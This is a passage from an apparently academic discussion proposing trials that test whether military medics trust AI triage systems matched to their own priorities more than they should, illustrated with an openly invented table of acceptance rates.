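McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, call it essential to evaluate whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted". A trial can measure both only if it varies similarity and correctness separately. Researchers could give each medic a matched AI and an unmatched one, and have both make some decisions that are plainly right and some that are plainly wrong. An independent panel would define "wrong" in advance, from the medical facts and the law. The medic would accept or override each decision. In this invented result, the medic trusts the matched AI more but with less reason:

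| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched AI | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Unmatched AI | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The last column shows whether trust is deserved, because deserved trust should fall when the AI is wrong. The wrong decisions must include mistakes that the medic's own profile makes likely. For example, an AI matched to a medic with high affiliation focus should sometimes send help to a stable comrade while a foreign soldier struggles to breathe. The AI should also make some purely medical mistakes, to show whether shared priorities make medics less careful about facts.

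Cases without a right answer need a different measure. A few days later, researchers could show rested medics the same decisions along with the best argument for the other option, without saying which AI made each decision. They could then ask whether the medics would still defend those decisions. Potential patients should judge the decisions too, since they would bear the consequences. Smith and colleagues also call for studies that follow trust over time, including after the AI has made errors. It would be worrying if a medic kept trusting the AI after an error because it "thinks like me."

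If medics caught a matched AI's mistakes as often as an unmatched one's, DARPA could use matching to get medics to delegate more without making them less vigilant. If they caught fewer of the matched AI's mistakes, an armed force could still use operator profiles but have another medic, or an AI with different priorities, review the decisions.
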